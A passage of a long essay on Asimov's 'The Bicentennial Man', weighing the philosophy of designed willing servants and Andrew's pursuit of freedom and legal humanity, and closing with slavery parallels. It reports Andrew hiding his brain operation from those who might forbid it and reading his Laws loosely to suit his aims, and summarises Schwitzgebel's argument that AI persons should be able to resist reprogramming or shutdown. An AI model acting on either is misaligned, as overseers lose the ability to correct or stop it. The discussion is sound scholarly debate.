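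Anderson's evidence cannot rule this reading out, for the reason Calvin gives about Byerley. She argues that Byerley would prove he was not a robot if he broke a rule, but that his keeping the rules proves nothing either way. Similarly, Andrew's ingenuity in keeping the Laws cannot show that he was able to break them.

How much freedom he gained also depended on which Law constrained him. "Harm" and "existence" are vague enough that, given time to think, he could interpret them to suit his aims. An order to undress leaves much less to interpret, and the person who gives it may not wait a full minute for an answer. Andrew interpreted the First and Third Laws very loosely, but he never flatly refuses a clear human order in any scene.

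Andrew seems to have understood this. When Li-hsing learned what he had done to his brain, she seized his arm and told him, "Change it back." He said the operation had caused too much damage to be reversed, rather than refusing. He had kept the plan from her and from his own lawyers because he was sure they would stop him. An order not to go might have been enough.

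## Robots built never to ask for freedom

### How U.S. Robots changed its products

Andrew's talent worried U.S. Robots long before his lawyers did. When Sir showed Mansky Andrew's carving, the company was experimenting with generalized pathways, the brain design that had made Andrew so flexible. Sir was certain that Mansky dropped the design after he took a good look at Andrew. Before Andrew asked for his freedom, Sir told him that the newer models were worthless because they "do what they're designed for and never stray".

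By the time Andrew met Smythe-Robertson, nearly a century after the visit to Mansky, the company could make each brain precisely and train the robot for a single job. Paul complained that his receptionist needed guidance whenever anything unusual happened. Andrew had just seen this robot, which was disturbed by having to deal with a nonhuman visitor. Smythe-Robertson replied that Paul would be much more displeased if it improvised.

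The lease gave the company a second safeguard. The company took every robot back by the twenty-fifth year, and Andrew observed that it now "extorted" the necessary consent from customers as a condition of the lease. It did not ask for the robot's consent. Andrew was about thirty when he requested his freedom, so under these terms the company would have replaced him before any case reached court. Even a customer as stubborn as Sir could not have refused to hand him over.

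After Andrew got his android body, Smythe-Robertson went further and had U.S. Robots make gigantic positronic brains, each controlling between a dozen and a thousand brainless robots by microwave. The company claimed that this was more efficient, but Paul took it as a backlash against Andrew. He said the central brain would have no body that it might want changed, and "the body will have no brain to wish anything". Paul was guessing at the motive, but the design does defeat his earlier argument against the company, which depended on one brain owning one ageing body.

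Some years later, Earth had a billion people and at least as many robots, of which perhaps no more than thirty per cent had brains of their own. Magdescu expected the robots with brains to go into space and only brainless ones to stay on Earth. Andrew used the change to his advantage when a legislator told him that her colleagues feared setting a precedent. He assured her that there would never be another free robot and that she could check with U.S. Robots.

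### The gap in the ruling

The judge had protected minds that can understand and want freedom. His ruling governs how people treat such a mind but does not require anyone to make one, so U.S. Robots could build robots it did not cover without defying him. A brain too narrow to understand freedom falls outside the ruling. A body with no brain does too, because nobody can deny freedom to something without a mind. A brain that understands freedom but never wants it is exempt only if the ruling is read narrowly, as requiring an actual desire for freedom.

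Tooley would protect a slave who would want freedom if nobody had conditioned him out of it. His reasoning doesn't cover a robot that has wanted to serve since its first moment, because the robot had no earlier wishes for anyone to suppress.

The central brains may be a weak point in the company's plan. A mind that can run a thousand robots at once may well be able to understand freedom, and lacking a body would not stop it from wanting things. If one of them asked to be free, the judge's ruling would apply to it as clearly as it did to Andrew, and far more than one valet would be at stake. Asimov does not mention any such request.

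### The surgeon's answers

The robot surgeon that performs Andrew's last operation is the kind of robot the company had set out to build. Andrew asks whether it has ever thought it would like to be a man. It hesitates, as though the question had no place in its pathways, and replies that it is a robot. Andrew asks whether being a man would be better. The surgeon says it would be better "to be a better surgeon", and that it could be one only as a more advanced robot, not as a man. When Andrew asks whether it takes offence that he can make it stand up or sit down just by telling it to, it answers, "It is my pleasure to please you, sir."

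The robot surgeon has an ambition and a sensible reason for not wanting to be human. It doesn't share Andrew's belief that it is better to be human, for which he is about to give his life. But all its reasons concern how well it does its job, and it mentions no interest of its own that might compete with the job.

The robot surgeon's talk of pleasure is weak evidence that it is content, since a designer could make a robot say such things whatever it felt. The Second Law would also keep it working even if it hated the work. A few moments after speaking of pleasure, the surgeon objects to operating on Andrew, then obeys his order anyway.

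Philosophers who argue about willing servants usually leave out this kind of compulsion. In *Against Willing Servitude*, later accepted by the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Bales (2024) calls an artificial servant willing if it desires to serve and has no contrary desires. To test his argument against the hardest case, he imagines servants that are about as intelligent as humans, want nothing unconnected with their service, enjoy it, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave whenever they liked. They have also wanted to serve since they came into existence.

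The surgeon is less capable than that and cannot walk out, but it does seem to enjoy its service and want nothing else. The dispute over whether to build such a being arises only if it has moral standing, so suppose the surgeon does.

### The case for contented servants

Petersen (2007) is the main defender of such servants. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, he concludes that people may build and employ nonhuman persons designed to want jobs that humans find unpleasant. His favourite example is a robot that gets as much pleasure from the look and smell of clean laundry as humans get from sex. This seems an arbitrary thing to enjoy, but so is tea. Breeders have given retrievers a love of fetching, and it would be unkind to stop a retriever from fetching just because its owner benefits.

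Petersen presents followers of Kant with a dilemma about a robot built to do laundry. If the robot cannot be autonomous, using it wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine. If it can be autonomous, then clean laundry is one of its own ends, and people respect those ends by letting it do the laundry.

A few years later Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, reached the same conclusion by small steps. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes a person to any specification. It might first make an ordinary baby from the DNA of two willing parents, and then make someone with the same interests out of metal, which should make no moral difference. The next person dislikes tobacco and loves sculpture or mathematics, tastes that many parents already try to encourage. The one after that enjoys helping people above all else, and the last enjoys laundry. Petersen can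 find no point in the series where using the machine becomes wrong.

He compares the person who loves to help with a robot under Asimov's Three Laws, except that this person would help artificial people too. The comparison fits the First Law much better than the Second, because someone who loves helping others can still refuse when a stranger on the road tells him to undress.

This difference matters for the surgeon. Petersen says a being is a slave only if somebody forces it to work against its will, so he denies that his robots, which want to work, are slaves. He also believes that nobody can own a person, and that a laundry robot must be free to leave if it reasons its way out of loving laundry. Doing so might be as hard for the robot as giving up food or sex is for a human, but he thinks a person must at least be able to reflect on its desires and reject them.

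Petersen would therefore have had to side with Andrew in court. He could accept the robot surgeon's love of surgery, but not a Second Law that makes the robot operate after it has objected. His defence of designed servants doesn't cover the robots that U.S. Robots sells.

Mark Walker had already imagined such a servant in 2006, a robot nanny called the Mary Poppins 3000 that is satisfied only when it looks after one particular family's children. In the passage Petersen quotes, Walker calls it a "happy slave" and says its makers have taken away its ability to choose and carry out a plan for its own life.

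Bales thinks complaints about ownership and force miss the central problem, because a willing servant would serve even if nobody owned or forced it. That is true of the servants he imagines. But in Asimov's story, U.S. Robots leases out and replaces its robots, and any human can command them, so Walker's charge is stronger against that company than against a maker who lets its robots leave.

The surgeon has no plan of life apart from the job it was made for, whereas Andrew has had several. He tells Paul that he has been an artist and a historian and now wants to study his own new body, because he lives too long for a single career. Andrew does well on Walker's test except when someone gives him an order, which he must obey.

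### Where the wish to serve comes from

Petersen's best reply to Walker is that nobody chooses all their own desires. Evolution made humans like sugar, and they are no less free when they eat cake. He imagines a distant future in which natural selection has given people a much stronger love of art or science. They would be as free as people are now. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of them, and it would be strange if the copy were less free than the original.

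Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that a mind's history matters as well as its finished state. They describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first thought is to plunge into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission, and whose makers have ensured that it will do so with ecstatic pleasure. Second Probe makes the same journey with the same reasoning and joy, but robot parents raised it, it went to school, and it chose solar science after considering other lives. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. They propose that makers give any artificial mind with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values enough time and opportunity to explore those values and perhaps change them.

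Andrew had that opportunity by accident. In his first thirty years he read a library, learned a trade, and talked with Little Miss about freedom. The company trains its later robots precisely for their jobs and replaces them when they are old, so they have little chance to discover anything else. The surgeon's history is therefore much more like Sun Probe's than Andrew's.

Bales also thinks history matters, but he concedes more to Petersen. He accepts that an outside cause does not in itself make a desire less one's own. He doubts that people would be less autonomous if a god had designed them, as long as the god wanted them to flourish and left them room to decide how. He objects instead to making someone *as a servant*.

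He explains the difference with a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into thinking just like Ann. Most people would say that only Ann governs herself, even though the two students now have similar minds.

Mele would explain this by saying that the dean has compelled Beth. On his view, a maker compels a new being if the maker gives it desires so deep that it cannot get rid of them in practice. Humans may have a few desires like this, such as those for food and warmth, but they also have many others, while a servant that wants only to serve has no others.

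Bales prefers a different explanation. He thinks an outside influence on a person's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for that person as an agent, and only another agent can show that. This gives him an answer to Petersen's exact copy, because the person who presses the button can treat someone as a tool, while natural selection cannot.

However, if U.S. Robots made two identical surgeons, one on purpose and one through a factory error, Bales's answer would apparently commit him to the odd conclusion that only the one made on purpose had lost autonomy through its creation. He can defend this because he thinks autonomy depends partly on how people relate to one another. That is plausible for slavery, since nobody can tell from a man's thoughts alone whether somebody owns him. It is less plausible as a claim about how well the two surgeons think for themselves, because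 they think exactly alike.

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski avoids this difficulty by criticising the makers. He grants that building such servants might do more good than harm, and that they might be autonomous on some accounts. But he argues that anyone who creates such beings displays the vice of manipulativeness, as summarised in Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025). If Paul was right about the company's motives, U.S. Robots is a clear example, since it chose its robots' minds to suit its customers and save itself trouble. The company can't have manipulated Andrew into carving, because nobody there expected him to carve, but it deliberately gave him his obedience and cautious manners.

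Chomanski's charge may be too broad. In *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, Maciej Musiał observes that it applies to many kinds of artificial person besides servants, although he thinks some designs could escape it. If a company tried to please its critics by making every robot long for freedom, it would also be choosing the robots' desires for its own reasons.

### What the wish is for

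Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that a contented servant could have chosen its work after long reflection and still want the wrong thing. Their example is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner, Bertie Wooster, smile. Jeeves wants whatever Wooster wants, and if Wooster changes his mind for no reason, Jeeves must change his too. If Wooster died, Jeeves would have to rebuild all his desires, whereas Wooster could mourn Jeeves and carry on much as before. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that Jeeves lacks self-respect, and say that makers should give any artificial being with humanlike moral standing a proper appreciation of its own worth.

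Bales calls such desires derivative. He compares the willing servant with a wife in an essay by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, but even she has some wishes of her own. A being hardly governs itself if it always checks what somebody else wants before it wants anything.

The surgeon fits this description when it says that obedience is its pleasure. Its love of surgery is different, because a being can want to operate well regardless of what anyone else wants. Many human surgeons live for their work, and we don't usually think they lack self-respect. Bales would still object that the company gave the robot this love because it was useful.

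Schwitzgebel offers a better way to tell devotion from servility. He describes Cam, a sixty-year-old man who has cleaned the student cafeteria at his university since graduating in the 1980s. Cam likes the job and has never wanted promotion. He reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. But he would not give the motorcycle to somebody just because they wanted it, and an employee who respects himself will quit if conditions become bad enough. The robot surgeon could not quit, and it gives no sign that it would want to.

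One could object that nobody has frustrated the surgeon's wishes, since it wants to operate and does, while Andrew spent decades wanting things he could not have. Bales answers that having no independent desires makes the surgeon's condition worse in terms of autonomy. The wife in Hill's example may feel thwarted because part of her still wants something else.

Schwitzgebel admits that this will not persuade a classical utilitarian, who judges actions by the pleasure and suffering they produce. A world full of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure. He responds mainly by appealing to intuition, asking readers to imagine a being that doesn't recognise its own worth, and then the same being recognising it, with as little else changed as possible. He thinks the change makes the world better, even before considering its consequences.

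A sense of its own worth, though, would help a robot only if it could also refuse orders. If the company gave the surgeon that sense and left the Second Law alone, the result could be grim, because the surgeon would know that its life mattered and still have to take itself apart if a stranger told it to. Andrew is in that position. He thought his freedom was worth his entire fortune, but the Second Law kept him from getting up off the road.

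The two robots therefore lack different parts of autonomy. Andrew has aims of his own but cannot always act on them. The surgeon can nearly always do what it wants, but the company decided what it would want.

### Whether a maker can wrong its servant

Petersen also raises what philosophers call the nonidentity problem, which he finds dizzying. If making the laundry robot is wrong, it is unclear whom the act wrongs. Had the maker pressed the sculptor button instead, the result would have been a different person, and the laundry robot would never have existed, so it cannot complain that it would have been better off as a sculptor.

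Petersen allows that choosing the launderer *instead of* the sculptor might be wrong because the world would contain less well-being. But a maker could press both buttons. The second press would add a contented life, and Petersen doesn't see how that could be wrong unless it is also wrong to breed animals, whose pleasures are simpler still. The same defense applies to U.S. Robots, because this surgeon would not have existed without the company's plans. The company never took a surgeon that longed to paint and made it love surgery.

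Bales replies that people can wrong someone without making them worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may do her no harm, but he has still overridden her choice. Bales also cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's imagined case of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka both condemn the couple even if the child would rather live as a slave than not live. Schwitzgebel adds the case of parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it nine happy years and then kill it painlessly.

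These examples show that a worthwhile life does not excuse everything its creators do. They are less helpful about the surgeon, because the wife made her own choice and an enslaved child would presumably grow up wanting to be free. Bales must still show that autonomy matters to a being that will never miss it. He thinks it does because autonomy is one of the central goods of a life like that being's, but he admits he may be applying human standards to minds that need something else.

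Petersen is no more certain, and says he sometimes cannot shake the feeling that something is wrong with his conclusion. He gives such feelings little weight, though, because people have so often had them about anyone unfamiliar. In the 2007 paper, he also warned that the makers of such robots would have strong financial reasons to believe his arguments, and he recommended a wide margin for error.

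### The danger of a mind that can refuse

Schwitzgebel's paper of 2025 is the most direct challenge to the Three Laws. In a note he cites them as a famous fictional example of making artificial minds safe by making them subordinate. He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. Then he argues as follows:

1. Safe and aligned systems cannot reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression.
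2. Any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

He means rebellion literally. He thinks that if people treat such beings badly enough, the beings should be able to fight back and should be inclined to resist anyone who tries to reprogram them or shut them down.

Andrew is an awkward test case. He is neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense, since he pursued his own goals and threatened to ruin a company's business to reach them. But under the Laws, he could reject many of his designers' values and still could not rebel, or even resist the men on the road. The surgeon, which rejects nothing its designers wanted, is much closer to what Schwitzgebel means. To satisfy Schwitzgebel, U.S. Robots would have to give up unconditional obedience and relax the First Law so that a robot could injure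 someone trying to dismantle it.

Most of Andrew's neighbours would have found this alarming, and with some reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that artificial minds free to choose their own values might be less useful and pose "substantially more risk to human existence". They suggest it might be wisest never to create such minds. Schwitzgebel would allow an exception to his own policy if all humanity were at risk and only a safe and aligned superintelligence could save it.

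Andrew predicted that U.S. Robots, which was redesigning its robots to avoid another Andrew, would eventually build one vast brain to control several billion bodies. He thought this was dangerous because it would put all the eggs in one basket. Such a brain would be far riskier to free than a single robot. A robot that is free to refuse can do only as much harm as its one body allows, but if a brain with billions of bodies could refuse, human beings might have no way to stop it.

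### Rewriting the judge's rule

None of these philosophers discusses the wording of the ruling, but their arguments suggest how they would want a court to change it.

| Position | Likely change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Petersen | Nobody may own a person or force one to work, whether or not it has asked to be free. |
| Walker | Nobody may deprive a person of the ability to choose a plan for its own life. |
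| Schwitzgebel and Garza | A mind able to reflect on its values must have time and experience in which to question them. |
| Bales | Makers should not create persons merely to serve. |
| Schwitzgebel | Makers may not build persons that are unable to refuse or rebel. |
| Chomanski | No change. |

Petersen's change would end the surgeon's lease and the forced operations, but it would help less than it seems to, since the surgeon likes operating and would probably continue for that reason. Bales's change would come too late for the surgeon, which already exists. He says he is asking whether people should create willing servants, not how they should treat existing ones. He also concludes only that there are strong moral reasons against creating willing servants, which other reasons might outweigh, so a court that banned creating them would be going further than he does.

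Chomanski belongs at the bottom of the table because he separates morality from law. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, he argues that building servile persons may well be wrong, but that this alone is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime. On that view, the judge could disapprove of everything U.S. Robots did after the ruling and still lack justification for stopping it.

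A judge who wanted to help the surgeon would struggle to find a remedy. Telling it to do as it pleases would change nothing. The court could have an engineer rewrite its brain so that it longed for freedom, but that would be doing to the surgeon what the dean did to Beth. Even Petersen thinks it is plainly wrong to replace an existing person's desires against their will. The court could offer the surgeon other work and see whether its interests grew, although its narrow brain might not let them.

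It is also hard to see who would bring the surgeon's case. Andrew had a grievance and Little Miss to speak for him, but the surgeon has no complaint, so a stranger would have to sue on its behalf for something it doesn't want.

A rule about manufacture would avoid both problems, because a regulator could apply it before any robot existed. U.S. Robots could comply by selling only machines without minds. Schwitzgebel would have no objection, since he says anyone who wants a safe and aligned machine should make one that lacks moral standing. The brainless bodies would pass immediately, but the company would still have to justify the central brains.

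## Why freedom was not enough: the campaign for legal humanity

While U.S. Robots was making sure that no later robot would ask for freedom, Andrew came to want more than freedom. He told Magdescu that his body was a canvas on which he intended to draw. Magdescu guessed that the picture was a man, called this "a puny ambition" and said Andrew was already better than a man. Years later, U.S. Robots gave a dinner for the hundred and fiftieth anniversary of Andrew's construction, and Magdescu toasted him as the Sesquicentennial Robot. Andrew did not like the title. He could show a full range of human expressions by then, but he sat through the ceremony without showing any.

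### Human in practice, robot in law

When Andrew came back from the Moon, he told DeLong that human scientists there had taken his orders and that robots had deferred to him as they would to a human being. He asked why, then, he was not one. DeLong, who had just stopped himself from saying "Mr. Martin", replied that Andrew was already a human being de facto (in practice), but Andrew wanted to be one de jure (in law).

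DeLong said however much Andrew resembled a human being, he wasn't one. Andrew asked in what way he wasn't, since he had a human shape, some of his organs were identical to those in human patients, and he had contributed as much to art, literature and science as anyone alive. DeLong said he would ask for nothing more, but that only an act of the World Legislature could define Andrew as human, and he didn't expect one.

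Andrew's evidence was weaker than DeLong allowed. Andrew had designed the organs he shared with patients, so the resemblance came partly from people becoming more like him. His contributions to science didn't show that he was human, since most people make none and nobody doubts their humanity. The robots on the Moon deferred to him, but that shows only how human he looked. Still, he was right to want more than good treatment, because people who treat someone as human out of courtesy can stop at any time.

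### The right to life

Li-hsing, who chaired the Legislature's Science and Technology Committee, asked Andrew what rights he could possibly want that he didn't have. He named the right to life, since people could dismantle a robot at any time. She replied that a human being could be executed at any time. Andrew answered that an execution required due process, whereas "Only the word of a human being in authority is needed to end me."

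Andrew was complaining about procedure. Before the state executes a man, it must accuse him of something and give him a chance to answer. Andrew had argued for his freedom before a judge, but he had no right to a hearing before being destroyed.

This is surprising after his earlier victories. Andrew had told U.S. Robots that he owned himself. If so, nobody should have been able to take him apart without asking him, but no court had ruled on that claim. The robot-protection law dealt with harmful orders, so it may not have covered a technician who dismantled him directly. The freedom ruling did not mention killing. A lawyer could have argued that destroying Andrew would also deny him his freedom, but nobody in the story tries this.

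Andrew then admitted that he had another reason. "The truth is I want to be a man," he said, and he had wanted it through six generations of human beings. If he had wanted only safety, a narrower law requiring a trial before anyone could dismantle a free robot would have been enough. It would have applied to only one robot, and legislators could have passed it without deciding what a human being is.

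Li-hsing said that the Legislature could declare Andrew a man, just as it could declare a stone statue a man, and was about as likely to do either. People still distrusted robots, and her colleagues would worry about the precedent. She also warned him that if his campaign for the right to life made the issue too heated, dismantling him might look like the easiest way to settle it. His work on artificial organs would not save him, because people would say he had done it to turn human beings into robots or robots into human beings. She promised to support him unless it threatened her career, and told him that the issue was not central to her beliefs.

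### The suit over an artificial heart

Feingold and Martin began with a lawsuit claiming that nobody had to pay debts to a person with a prosthetic heart, arguing that a robotic organ took away the person's humanity and constitutional rights. The firm intended to lose. It fought skilfully at every stage, but in a way that forced the courts to reject its argument as broadly as possible. It carried the case up to the World Court, which took years and cost millions of dollars. When the firm finally lost, DeLong held what amounted to a victory party.

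The method depended on the courts' sympathy for the creditor. Judges who would have hesitated to help a robot had no wish to strip a heart patient of his rights. A cautious court could have ruled only that one artificial organ did not make somebody a machine. But if the firm's lawyers then asked about a second organ and a third, the court would have to name a limit or say that there was none. Asimov doesn't describe the hearings, but DeLong reported that the World Court eventually ruled that no number of artificial parts could stop a human body from being human. The public fiercely supported a broad definition of humanity, since everyone hoped to get artificial organs if they needed them to stay alive.

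This helped Andrew less than DeLong's party suggested. The court had decided that a human being does not lose his humanity by acquiring artificial parts. Andrew needed it to decide that a robot can gain humanity by acquiring organic parts, and that does not follow from the first ruling.

Real people also treat the two cases differently. *The Eternal Robot*, a study of how people think about robots and the self, asked some participants to consider a human whose parts were replaced with robotic ones, and others a robot whose parts were replaced with human ones. If participants thought the change was still incomplete after every part had been replaced, the researchers asked them why. Of the 235 people who considered the robot, 81 gave a reason why it was not yet fully human, while only 29 of the 246 who considered the human gave a reason why he was not yet fully a robot. The researchers concluded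 that humanness seems harder to gain than robotness. Still, about two thirds of the people who considered the robot gave no such reason, so Andrew's lawyers could reasonably hope that the public might accept him as human.

The World Court had also made the brain its criterion of humanity. Human beings have an organic brain made of cells, and Andrew had a positronic one of platinum and iridium. DeLong told him that nobody, not even Andrew, knew how to build an artificial brain close enough to the organic kind to satisfy the court. Such a brain would not have helped him anyway, since by Paul's earlier argument a robot with a new brain would be somebody else.

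### Defining a brain by what it does

By the time Li-hsing had one more vote to try for, her support for Andrew had made it certain that she would lose her seat. She could have abandoned him, as she had once warned she might, but she decided that another term was not worth doing so.

Andrew asked Li-hsing whether they could force a functional definition, under which a brain would be anything "capable of a certain level of thought". This would have brought the law on humanity much closer to the freedom ruling, which was also based on what a mind could do. Li-hsing said it wouldn't work. People had constructed his brain, whereas human brains developed, and to anyone who wanted to keep robots out, that difference was "a steel wall a mile high and a mile thick". She was predicting how her colleagues would vote and did not say that Andrew's definition was wrong. She thought they had already won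 over everyone who would listen to reason.

Her objection also differed from the World Court's, because the court cared about the brain's material and the people she described cared about its origin. An organic brain grown in a factory might satisfy the court, but it would not satisfy them. In *The Eternal Robot*, the most common kind of reason participants gave for denying that the robot had become human was the unnatural way it came into being, which made up 32 per cent of the reasons. One participant wrote that it "has not developed naturally". About 14 per cent of the reasons were that an individual remains what it originally was, however many parts it exchanges, and no operation on Andrew could have satisfied people who thought that.

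The functional definition has problems that Li-hsing did not mention. If it requires a high level of thought, it excludes newborn babies, and if the level is low enough to include them, it also includes many animals. Andrew could have avoided this by following the judge in his freedom case and saying that a high level of thought is enough to make someone human but is not required, so that babies could qualify in some other way. But then U.S. Robots' central brains might also count as human, so the legislators' worry about a precedent had some rational basis.

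Anderson would call their resistance speciesism, the philosopher Peter Singer's word for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. Singer was writing about animals, and Anderson extends the word to machines. She also quotes Warren's claim that being genetically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. A legislature that agreed with Warren could have given Andrew the rights of a person without declaring him human, but he never asked for that, and it would not have made him a man.

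### The mortality argument

Andrew arranged to die because he believed that people's real objection to him was his immortality, not what his brain was made of or how it was built. After his last operation, he told Li-hsing that human brain cells must die, because nobody can replace them without changing the personality and so killing it. His own brain had lasted nearly two centuries and could last for centuries more. He said people can tolerate an immortal robot, since it doesn't matter to them how long a machine lasts, but not an immortal human being, because "their own mortality is endurable only so long as it is universal".

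This theory explains why people were happy to honour Andrew as a robot but refused to call him a man. It also fits what Paul told him when Paul expected to die soon: "Men are mortal, Andrew. We're not like you." Paul shrugged and said it didn't matter too much. Perhaps he could accept the difference easily because he thought of Andrew as another kind of being.

Nobody who opposes Andrew in the story mentions his lifespan. Gunn (2023), in *The Bicentennial Man by Isaac Asimov*, states as fact that the authorities turned Andrew down because of his immortality, but in the story this is only Andrew's guess. According to Anderson, George tells Andrew after the attack on the road that people fear a robot that can exist longer than they do. In the story, George says only that the fear of robots is a disease nobody has cured. Li-hsing, who knew the legislators far better than Andrew did, told him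 that his plan wouldn't work.

She was wrong about the result, but Andrew may still have been wrong about the cause. Asimov writes that the world was moved because Andrew had accepted even death to be human, and that "the sacrifice was too great to be rejected". Andrew could have become mortal without making a sacrifice. If his brain had started to fail because of a factory fault, people should have accepted him by his own theory, but Asimov's explanation would give them no reason to, because he would have sacrificed nothing.

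A less flattering explanation is that Andrew had become a much safer precedent. The legislators now had to accept only one robot, who had about a year to live, and any other robot that wanted the same treatment might also have to die for it.

### Two standards

The judge who freed Andrew asked whether his mind could understand freedom and want it. The World Court asked what kind of brain he had, and Andrew thought the public cared whether that brain would die. The table applies these three tests to different beings.

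| Being | Understands and wants freedom | Has an organic brain | Has a brain that must soon or eventually die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Adult with every organ replaced except the brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew before his last operation | Yes | No | Not for centuries |
| Andrew after his last operation | Yes | No | Yes |

The operation changed only the last answer for Andrew. His brain was still platinum and iridium, so he never met the World Court's criterion, and the Legislature must have decided to make him human anyway. A dog passes both of the tests that excluded Andrew, so neither test can explain what makes someone human, and at most they give reasons for excluding a robot. Blum suggests looking for the meaning of humanity at its margins, in attempts to keep certain beings out. The World Court did something like this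 when it started with a heart patient whom everybody wanted to include and produced a definition that left out Andrew.

Andrew wins his freedom because he understands it and wants it, but this does not settle whether he is human. No one in the later campaign doubts that he can think or that he wants to be a man.

### What the act changed

The World President signed the act on the two-hundredth anniversary of Andrew's construction, as people watched from Earth, the Moon and the Mars colony. Andrew was in a wheelchair. The President recalled the title Andrew had received fifty years earlier and declared him the Bicentennial Man, addressing him as "Mr. Martin".

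Asimov does not give the wording of the act. If it made Andrew human for all legal purposes, nobody in authority could have him dismantled without a trial, which was the right he had first asked Li-hsing for. But the act came when his brain was already running down beyond repair.

Nothing in the story suggests that the act changed Andrew's brain. If someone had ordered him to lie on the floor the next day, the Second Law should still have made him do it. But the act may have affected how the Laws applied to him. If his brain now classed him as human, an order to take himself apart would be an order to harm a human, and the First Law would make him refuse. The two robots in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" had already shown how much a robot's behavior can depend on whom it counts as human. Even if Andrew counted himself as human, he would still have had to obey a humiliating order that did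 him no harm. And the President's signature might not have been enough to change how his brain classed him.

### Whether Andrew won

Dynamic Subspace's *Recovered Writing*, an essay on the story and its film version, treats the ending as a triumph. It argues that Andrew frees himself from servitude through his creative work and the rebuilding of his body, then convinces society to give him the same status as a human being. The essay also says that he transcends the Three Laws. That goes too far, because he gets round the First and Third Laws by interpreting them and never escapes the Second. But he did become a man in law, as he wanted. Liptak thinks Asimov concludes that human life is special because it ends. If so, death is the last thing Andrew needs in order to share that life, and also what he must accept in return. The novelist Robert Silverberg, who later expanded the story, told Liptak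 that it was about a robot who "wants to prove that he's human by dying".

Other critics focus more on what Andrew had to give up. Tassanyi (2025), in *Robot jako cizinec*, a Czech dissertation, applies methods developed for studying national and ethnic stereotypes to fictional robots. She finds that people in the story will recognise Andrew as an equal only if he takes on human traits, including human emotions and a human body. Chang (2024), in *Perceiving the Human through the Nonhuman*, notes that in becoming human he gives up many benefits he enjoyed as an immortal machine. Chang thinks the story has less to teach about the status of robots than about which qualities are authentically human. Anderson quotes Magdescu's remark that Andrew was better than a man, and suggests that he was better than most people partly because he was not carried away by emotional antipathy. If she is right,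 he was seeking the approval of people who were morally worse than he was.

Kowalczyk (2018), in *Paradoxes of Transrobotism*, reads the film as a criticism of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits. Andrew changes himself in the opposite direction, so Kowalczyk takes the film to affirm humanity as conservative opponents of the movement define it. This would be harder to argue about the original story, where Andrew becomes more human while the devices he patents make people more like robots. Photoptic cells replace Paul's failing eyes, and Asimov remarks that this brought him closer to Andrew. The World Court let people replace as much of their bodies as they liked without losing their rights, provided they kept their brains.

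Tassanyi's reading describes the Legislature best. The Legislature refused Andrew when he could already think, work and suffer disappointment like a man, and accepted him only after he had arranged to die. But he offered to die without any court or legislator asking him to.

On his deathbed, Andrew was delighted to be a man and wanted that to be his last thought. Instead he thought of Little Miss, whom Anderson calls the one human who had accepted and appreciated him from the beginning. She did so when he still had a metal body and belonged to her father.

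## What the story takes from the history of American slavery

Andrew pays for his freedom, argues for it in court, and later discovers that two strangers can still do almost anything to him. Similar things happened to enslaved and freed people in America. Critics disagree about whether Asimov was writing about them, and about how far their history applies to a robot.

### Buying freedom

Some slaves paid for their own manumission, the legal release by an owner. After southern legislatures relaxed their rules in the 1780s, thousands of people became free through self-purchase or an owner's decision, according to the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *To Live and Die in the Land of their Nativity*.

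Equiano gives a slightly older account of self-purchase, one of the fullest, in *The Interesting Narrative of the Life of Olaudah Equiano*. He bought his freedom in July 1766 on Montserrat, a British island in the Caribbean, from Robert King, a Quaker merchant from Philadelphia. According to Carey's *Equiano Gains his Freedom*, King had promised to free him for forty pounds, the price King had paid for him, and had put him to work on a ship, where he could earn the money through small-scale trading.

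When Equiano had about forty-seven pounds, he asked the ship's captain how to offer to buy his freedom. The captain told him to come while he and King were at breakfast. King recoiled, asked where the money had come from, and said he would never have made the promise if he had expected Equiano to raise the sum so soon. The captain clapped King on the back and told him to take the money. He said Equiano had been bringing King over a hundred pounds annually and would go on saving him money, "as he will not leave you".

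This is very close to the scene in the Martin house. Andrew's offer upset Sir too, and Little Miss played the captain's part, even assuring him that Andrew would stay. Both bargains depended on the owner's goodwill. Slave law generally treated a slave's earnings as his master's, so King could have taken the money and kept Equiano, just as Sir could have kept Andrew's savings. Equiano thought that if the captain had died five months earlier, he would have gained his freedom later, if at all.

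The captain was only partly right that Equiano would stay. Equiano wanted to go to London, but King and the captain asked him to stay, and out of gratitude he signed on as a sailor at thirty-six shillings a month. He left King's service the following year. Little Miss could be surer of Andrew, because she said he could not help being loyal.

Equiano did not need a court to free him. King sent him to the register office to have the document freeing him drawn up and signed it the same day, giving up "all right, title, dominion, sovereignty and property" in him. Its wording is much more definite than the ruling that freed Andrew, in which the judge never listed what Sir was giving up. But King could give up only his own power over Equiano, and other people soon tried to use the power they still had over him.

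### Suing for freedom

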